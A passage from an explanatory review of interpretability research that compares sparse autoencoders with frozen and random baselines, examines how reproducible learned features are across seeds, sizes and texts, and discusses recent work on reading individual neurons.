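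|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline claim is that the frozen baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But no single frozen dictionary has all these scores. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on RAVEL, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which trails the trained SAEs by more on probing.

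The strictly frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction. Among JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, explained variance was 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's random directions followed the overall spread of real activations, which helped its reconstruction. When the directions were instead drawn uniformly from all directions, the BatchTopK version's explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

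The gap on RAVEL is wider than it looks, because an intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline and the frozen decoder only 0.05. In single runs at an L0 of 160 or more, the frozen decoder did slightly better, scoring 0.57 to 0.62, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every kind of dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the frozen versions matched the trained ones only because the trained SAEs hardly beat doing nothing.

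Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether each frozen variant differed significantly from its trained counterpart, across two designs and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing, and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three runs each, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

### How much a cosine of 0.8 leaves free

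Most of the close scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how random its directions are. Shi and colleagues describe them as directions that "barely move" from where they started. Korznikov and colleagues chose the cosine limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 10% of its training, its explained variance was 0.82, close to its final 0.86, and its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. They also calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within that limit of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$.

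That figure is the chance that a soft-frozen direction could *match* the feature to within the limit. A direction can be a long way from a match and still contain a lot of learned information. At the limit, a direction of length 1 has the form

$$\hat w = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $s$ is the random start and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it, which training can choose freely. The squared length divides into 0.64 for the fixed part and 0.36 for the free part, so 36% of it is available for learning.

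In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. If training points $u$ along a feature, the latent's cosine with that feature is about 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical value. A sum of latents can align even more closely. If four latents each have their free part along the same feature, those parts add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, while the four unrelated starting directions add up to only about 0.8 × √4 = 1.6, so the sum has a cosine of 0.83 with the feature. A dictionary with 160 latents active per token can form many such combinations.

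Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. All the dictionaries in this table started from directions drawn uniformly at random, which is why the fully frozen decoder has an explained variance of 0.43 here.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Squared length free to learn | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
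| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and RAVEL change as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. The difference between 0.95 and fully frozen seems more revealing. Freeing 10% of the squared length raises explained variance by 0.26 and recovers most of the lost RAVEL score, so much of the soft-frozen decoder's performance comes from the small learned part. That decoder isn't really a random dictionary, and its scores don't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

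A dictionary in which hardly any direction could have a cosine much above 0.6 with a feature scored as well on RAVEL as a fully trained one. This version of RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so many poor latents can together produce a good edit. A high score is therefore evidence about the group of latents that the trained mask selects, but only weak evidence about any one of them.

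### Shuffling the directions

Another weakness of the frozen decoder as a control is that the encoder can still learn. The encoder determines when a latent is active, which is all that description scores and probing depend on.

Chanin showed this with a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer. In one version he shuffled the directions, so each latent was active on the same text as before but had another latent's direction. In another he randomized all the weights and set the threshold to keep the same number of latents active.

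| Dictionary | Probing, five latents | Description score | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling makes the dictionary useless for reconstruction or intervention but doesn't change its probing and description scores. Those scores therefore can't show that a latent has the right direction, though they may show something about the text that activates it.

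The fully random dictionary did worse on every test, but it still reached 0.744 on probing. With 16,384 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A researcher who saw only the probing score might mistake the dictionary for a weak but working SAE.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant frozen dictionary for descriptions, since its latents respond to random combinations of the activation's entries. About 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7, while the average score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some of the frozen encoder's latents had abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people. So a random encoder could produce a single latent with a convincing description, but probably not a dictionary in which most latents score around 0.9.

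### Differences too small to trust

Comparisons between trained and frozen dictionaries also depend on how noisy the tests are. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them.

| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
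| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the version of the one-latent probing test with few datasets. The gap they found between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder, 0.03, is about the smallest difference this test can reliably detect in single runs. Averaging three runs helps, but the near-tie on probing may be due as much to the test's low sensitivity as to the quality of the random dictionaries. The 113-dataset version would be better for repeating the comparison.

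These thresholds cover only the noise in the test, and training adds more. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and scored them with 34 measures. The differences between variants were distinguishable from the randomness of training on only seven measures, four of which measure reconstruction. On several others, including one-latent probing with few datasets, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs. The measures broadly agreed on how to rank very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for the four similar variants. Published claims that one design slightly improves on another therefore deserve suspicion unless the researchers repeated both the training and the test.

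### Which scores still count as evidence

Explained variance separates trained dictionaries from frozen ones more reliably than any other score here. But SAEs also reconstruct the activations of random transformers well, and on synthetic data they explained 71% of the variance while missing most of the features. High explained variance is therefore evidence that a dictionary has adapted to the activations, but it doesn't show that the dictionary has found the model's variables.

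A high average description score is little evidence of learning, since random transformers can match it. An individual latent is better evidence if it is active on many different words that share a meaning, because Heap and colleagues found such latents only in the trained model. Probing is informative only if it measures how much better a trained dictionary does than a random one of the same size across many datasets.

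Among the tests that involve the model's behaviour, RAVEL gives the strongest evidence for trained SAEs. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, shuffling the directions and freezing them each sharply lowered the RAVEL score. At the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained SAEs barely beat an intervention that does nothing, so RAVEL provides no evidence for them there.

None of these controls covers the interventions that support the strongest claims about features, such as the Texas and California swap. In that experiment, the researchers chose groups of latents by their descriptions and connections instead of training a mask to produce the right answer, so the result is harder to dismiss as a good combination of poor latents. But the experiment used a cross-layer transcoder, and Korznikov and colleagues tested no transcoders, though they point out that researchers could freeze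 a transcoder's encoder or decoder in the same way. Finding a usable "Texas" group in a frozen transcoder would badly weaken the case for features as variables, while failing to find one would make the case much stronger than any benchmark score has.

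## Repeating the extraction: seeds, sizes, texts and the theory of a unique answer

If a model has a definite set of features, two dictionaries trained separately on the same activations should learn roughly the same latents. Agreement wouldn't prove that the latents are the model's variables, because principal component analysis also gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, whether or not the model uses them. Disagreement is more informative, because two conflicting sets of latents can't both be the complete set of the model's variables.

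### Matching latents between dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary are in arbitrary order, so researchers first have to work out which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in another. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one dictionary contains A1 and A2, another contains B1 and B2, and the similarities are:

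| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If we match each latent in the first dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the second, A1 and A2 both match B1, and B2 is left unmatched. The *Hungarian algorithm* instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing.

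Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this algorithm twice, once on the encoder weights that determine when a latent is active and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold is an angle of about 45 degrees, so shared latents can still differ quite a lot. It is still far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

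### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set the starting weights. The resulting SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. A curve describing this decline fitted significantly better with a constant term, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many seeds were used.

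Many of these unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are hard to describe, but some have very good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and was active on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who had trained only that SAE might never have seen the citation latent.

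The overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. ReLU and Gated SAEs agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common. But a design can be sensitive to its seed and still be comparatively accurate. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK recovered far more of the true features than three other recent designs.

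Some of the disagreement may come from directions that haven't moved far from their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE reached most of its final accuracy while its directions still had cosines of about 0.8 with their starting values. Suppose two latents from different seeds are each 0.8 of their own starting direction plus 0.6 of the same feature. The starting directions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two latents is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both latents have learned the same feature, but they would count as different under the 0.7 rule.

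Training SAEs from the same seed can make their latents agree for reasons unrelated to the language model. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Some of the resemblance another team found between matching latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 may therefore have come from the SAEs' starting weights.

### How much data agreement takes

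In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even the smallest amount gave reconstructions close to the reference, and more data didn't consistently improve scores for descriptions or interventions. The latents matched the reference less closely. The last two columns give the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's rule.

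| Training activations | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

So two dictionaries can do about equally well on the standard tests while having few latents in common. Agreement is much higher by a weaker measure, which counts the latents that get the same partner whether they are paired by encoder or by decoder. Even with 5 million activations, this was 67% of BatchTopK latents. But these partners can have unrelated descriptions. In one pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was active on medical words and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

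The runs may also have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs, and in two of them the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With thousands of latents in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. Some of the agreement in the table may therefore come from a shared seed, and dictionaries with different seeds might agree less.

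Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents as both amounts grow, if certain conditions hold. One condition is that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, and another is that only one set of latents achieves that loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to a failure of the first condition, because the loss has many local minima and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. If the second condition fails, better training won't fix the disagreement, because more than one set of latents achieves the lowest loss.

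### Disagreement within a shared region

The unmatched latents seem to matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and sizes. The latents that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The others had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

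Those unstable latents pointed in different directions from seed to seed, but the directions lay in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space. For example, if two dictionaries each describe a ten-dimensional region with ten perpendicular directions, and one set is randomly rotated relative to the other, both sets span the same region. But a direction from one set typically has a cosine of about 0.3, positive or negative, with a direction from the other, so only about one in ten would have a match at 0.7.

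Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often give different coordinates for shared structure. The shared region is plausibly a property of the activations, while the individual directions in it depend on the seed. For example, two SAEs might divide the circle of weekdays at different points. This is better than if the latents were pure noise, but it is still a problem for someone who wants a list of variables, because the latents that a person would read and label change with the seed.

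### Larger dictionaries add, split and combine

Dictionary size is also a choice, and changing it changes the latents in several ways. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a single latent for base64 text became three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. This is called *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

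Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied these changes systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

Their first method, *stitching*, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, whereas if it rises, the smaller SAE already captured that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller GPT-2 SAE was below 0.7 mostly reduced the error, so the team used that threshold to classify latents as new.

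Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger one. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed something in the activations.

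Some of the other latents in larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The penalty on active latents favours the larger dictionary, although its "blue square" latent adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

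A *meta-SAE* is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE, to look for latents that are combinations of more basic ones. One was trained to reconstruct 49,152 latent directions from a GPT-2 SAE using 2,304 more basic directions, about four per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time when given descriptions of the latent's parts, compared with 20% by chance.

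The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size yields a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

The meta-SAE results are good evidence against treating SAE latents as indivisible, but they don't rule out that the model has indivisible features. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The parts for initial letters also look like absorption. A dictionary could mix the model's features together in this way even if the features were definite.

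### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues approach the question from the other side. They assume that indivisible, or *atomic*, features exist and work out how SAEs ought to behave if they do. Their postulate is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for a text $x$, the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ features, and $z(x)$ lists the features' values, which are never negative. For any text, at most $K$ of these values are above zero. The equation has no error term.

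The postulate also requires that the values can be recovered from the vector. For some positive constant $\gamma$, it demands that

$$\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. The number $2K$ appears because two texts with at most $K$ active features each can differ in at most $2K$ of them. If their feature values differ, $Av$ can't be zero, so the two texts can't have the same vector.

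Theorem 1 then states that the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one if the texts are rich enough that every set of $K$ features occurs together, with sufficiently varied values. No other dictionary that satisfies the same conditions and describes every vector exactly can use fewer than $K$ active features per text. Such a dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some text. Any such dictionary with the same size and the same limit on active features is the atomic one with its features in a different order.

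The colours and shapes show why the theorem requires rich texts. If blue and square both have the value 1 whenever they occur together, one "blue square" latent can replace two latents without error, so the nine combinations need fewer active latents than the six supposed atoms. If blue is sometimes at 1 while square is at 0.4, no single fixed direction can match every case. Real text probably isn't rich enough. For example, a model's feature for the word "short" would never occur without its feature for words that start with S.

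### The recovery principle and its predictions

Nobody knows how many atoms a real model has, and any dictionary researchers train is probably too small. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the *recovery principle*, is that an undersized dictionary still recovers the atoms most common in its training text, and recovers more of them as it grows.

They explain the idea with the example of someone who has to describe the view from a window using a small vocabulary. Most days there is a tree beside a sidewalk, and the made-up word "sidewalktree" describes both in one word instead of two. But when a tree appears alone, the speaker has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes an extra vocabulary entry and two words where "tree" would be enough. If trees and sidewalks appear separately often enough, "tree" and "sidewalk" are the more economical choice.

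The theorem gives a condition for recovering an atom. If $p_i$ is the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers it when

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all the atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. This is a weak guarantee. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number that the theorem guarantees grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary four times as large is sure to recover only about twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that. The theorem also assumes that the number of active latents is right and that training gets reasonably close to the lowest possible loss.

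The theory leads to three predictions:

- many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one trained on the same text;
- dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for whatever is common in both;
- large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and the specific ones that fall under them.

A general feature is always active when a specific one is. The recovery principle doesn't allow this, so the last prediction needs a separate theorem. That theorem guarantees only that some latent is active on the right texts, not that the latent has the right direction.

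### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models' embeddings of about 90 million texts. The models were Nvidia's Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. The team matched latents one to one by the cosine of their decoder directions, again with a cut-off of 0.7. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes.

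| Latents | Gemini, matched in a second seed | Gemini, matched in every larger size | Nemotron, matched in every larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The percentages for a second seed agree with Paulo and Belrose that larger dictionaries are less reproducible. But the *number* of latents that two seeds share rises from 470 to 17,856. Both facts fit the recovery principle, under which a growing dictionary should add reliable latents for common features along with a longer tail of unreliable ones for rare features. (Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions here, an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's.)

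Frequent latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a random latent with matches in every larger dictionary was more frequent than a random one without them 80% to 92% of the time. This isn't strong evidence for atoms, though. An SAE's loss gives more weight to frequent patterns whatever their source, so we would expect frequent latents to be more stable even without atoms.

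Peng and colleagues varied the training texts by using the full collection and four smaller mixtures, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that weren't. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of dictionaries, compared with at most 15% of principal components, and usually close to zero. They infer that the similarity of the texts can't fully explain the SAEs' agreement, but only two of the ten pairs of mixtures had no datasets in common. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because they must be perpendicular and small changes in the data can rotate them. A method that exploits sparsity might produce matching latents from similar texts whether or not those latents were atoms.

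The clearest example of a general feature returning is the feature for words that start with "a". The table shows the share of words on which the best latent for "a" was active.

| Latents in the Gemini dictionary | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip using three features, for pets, cats and dogs. A dictionary with one latent for these features learns a mixture that is active on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither latent is active on both animals. With three, it can give each feature its own latent. A researcher who saw only the two smaller dictionaries would therefore conclude that "pet" had split permanently.

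The cause may be the number of active latents rather than dictionary size, though. The two smaller dictionaries in the table had 32 active latents per text, and the largest had 128. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries 128, the dip disappeared. The team acknowledges that too few active latents may be the main reason for splitting, in which case splitting is weak evidence about whether a model's concepts divide without end.

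### Which latents are the atoms?

The theory also suggests a different interpretation of Leask and colleagues' result. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent was active on "transform" in mathematics, on electrical transformers, and on questions about Autobots, the robots from the *Transformers* films. The dictionary of 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each. Peng and colleagues approximated the mixed latent's direction by a weighted sum of 17 latents from the larger dictionary. They regard the mixed latent as a "molecule" made of atoms.

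Leask and colleagues did the opposite, breaking large-dictionary latents, such as the one for Einstein, into parts that resembled small-dictionary latents. Two sets of directions can often each be written as sums of the other, just as "cat" is half the sum of "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", so decomposing one dictionary into another doesn't show which is more basic. Peng and colleagues call their large-dictionary latents stand-ins for atoms rather than confirmed atoms. The better evidence for their reading is that the larger dictionary's latents had more coherent meanings, though that is a judgement about how well people can describe them.

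Applying the theory to a language model's computation also calls for caution, because Peng and colleagues studied only the final vector that each embedding model produces. No later layer uses that vector, so these tests can't show that the model computes with the latents. The researchers suggest trying the residual stream next.

Another difficulty is that the postulate requires an exact equation, while real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error. Nobody knows how much of the theory would still hold if the equation were only approximate. Circles may be a smaller problem than they seem. Peng and colleagues recovered a circular arrangement of the days of the year using only the values of twelve latents for months, not their directions. This shows that a list of single directions can retain the information in a circle, but not whether the model uses the circle or the single directions.

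### Features shared between models

If the atoms describe the world, or at least the text that people write about it, different models might learn the same ones. Peng and colleagues ran the two embedding models on the same 89 million texts and measured the correlation between the latents' values, because each model has its own coordinates and researchers can't compare directions between them.

With 131,072 latents in each dictionary, about 11,000 pairs (8% of the dictionary) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had a correlation of at least 0.5. The search was approximate, so the real numbers could be higher. As with seeds, larger dictionaries had more matches, but generally a smaller share of their latents had a match.

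Some pairs are very specific. Both models had a latent for trigonometric half-angle identities (a correlation of 0.58) and one for trade tariffs (0.65). Other pairs match only loosely. Both models had a latent for telescopes (0.60), but the Nemotron latent was also active on a passage about the lenses of a microscope, where the Gemini latent was at zero. A correlation at this level can mean that a concept covers different things in the two models, even when the same short label fits both latents.

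Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan, Torr and others, which found that SAE latents span similar spaces in different language models. This is weaker evidence than matching latents would be, because two dictionaries can span the same space with quite different directions.

Peng and colleagues suggest that models converge because compact descriptions of the same world tend to use the same concepts. The SAEs may instead be finding patterns in the text that almost any network would pass on. Even random weights preserve much of the sparse structure in their input, so an untrained network might also approximately satisfy the postulate and produce latents that recur across seeds and sizes. Peng and colleagues didn't match the latents of trained models against those of untrained ones on the same texts, which would have shown how much of the agreement depends on learning.

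## Comparing learned features with the model's own neurons

The latents in a dictionary depend on its seed, width and training text, but neurons are part of the model, so everyone who downloads Llama 3.1 8B gets the same ones. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because the model computes with them. Researchers gave up these advantages because neurons seemed unreadable, as they did in Jermyn's blind ratings, which was usually explained by superposition. In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons, and some of them now think the field abandoned them too early.

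One reason was that dictionaries had serious faults. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list error terms that nobody can interpret, latents that split or absorb one another, and the compute needed to train new dictionaries to follow a model through its own training. Another reason was that some earlier comparisons hadn't used neurons. The units that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied in BERT, and the ones that Cunningham and colleagues compared with SAE latents, were entries of vectors with no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues point out a similar problem in studies of circuits, which took as their baseline the entries of an MLP layer's *output*, where the layer's second weight table has already mixed the neurons together.

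### Gates and poles

Bricken and colleagues studied ReLU neurons, whose values are never negative. Many current open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, have gated neurons of a type called SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron reads the residual stream $h$ twice, along a "gate" direction $g$ and an "up" direction $u$, and multiplies the two results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\times(u\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

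It then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector specific to that neuron. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so a strongly negative gate reading nearly shuts the neuron off. The up reading isn't cut off this way, so it can make the neuron's value strongly negative.

| Gate reading | Up reading | Neuron's value | Effect on the stream |
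|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | Strong push along $w$ |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | Strong push the opposite way |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | Almost none |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Weak push along $w$ |

Researchers call the two signs of a neuron's value its *poles*. The text that produces a strong positive value may be unrelated to the text that produces a strong negative one. People usually start by listing the texts with the highest values, which covers only the positive pole. A neuron could also have a clear but unrelated role at each pole, so counting poles gives a different answer from counting neurons.

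### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons were the wrong units, we would expect to need a huge number of them to explain even a simple behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the task from Marks and colleagues' work on SAE circuits. The model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents".

1. Score. They compare the model's activations on "The parents" and "The parent" and estimate how much each neuron's change in value contributes to the choice of verb.
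2. Select. They keep the neurons with the highest scores, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns.
3. Test. On 40 new pairs, they set every neuron outside the selection to its average value and check whether the model still prefers the right verb. Then they do the reverse, replacing only the selected neurons.

The preference $m$ is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. *Faithfulness* measures how much of it survives when only the circuit is left:

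$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{circuit only}}-m_{\text{nothing left}}}{m_{\text{full model}}-m_{\text{nothing left}}}$$

Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the model with every neuron at its average by 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95. In the reverse test the same formula should give about 0, since removing the circuit should remove the preference. (Arora and colleagues call this second measure completeness, but it has nothing to do with Ameisen and colleagues' score of that name.)

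Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP output, but they were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the team changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. They had used integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's value in steps from one sentence to the other and averages the effects. They switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed, as attribution graphs do, and takes one calculation instead of the ten in their version of integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, which matched the SAEs. The team ran the final tests on the original model, so holding the nonlinear parts fixed affected only which neurons they chose.

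The factor of 100 is the more interesting result. The entries of the MLP output are close to an arbitrary set of coordinates, so comparing neurons with them is rather like comparing a dictionary with a random control. If neurons were equally arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect such a difference. However, a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The test shows that these neurons control the verb, but it doesn't show what each one does. Verb agreement is also one of the simplest things a language model does.

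Arora and colleagues therefore also tried the harder task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California is among the best evidence that a model computes with a variable for the state. Arora and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion, but it weakens the case that researchers need a learned dictionary to find that variable.

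### How many neurons have one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes the much broader claim that most neurons in modern models are readable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for those that seemed unreadable. He helped to establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 work that made the idea of polysemantic neurons famous, and he started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons. He calls the essay informal and a "working hypothesis". He also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The company was worth $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

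One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers used it as the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. When Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

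Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as an alternative to superposition. In his account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then learns to detect related things, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Under superposition they would be, since in that theory the network combines inputs because they rarely occur together.

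In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% aren't yet understood. Hindustan Times also gives his new estimate for GPT-2 XL, the model the OpenAI project described in 2023.

| Estimate | Model | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
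| About 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that passed the most generous automated measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job |

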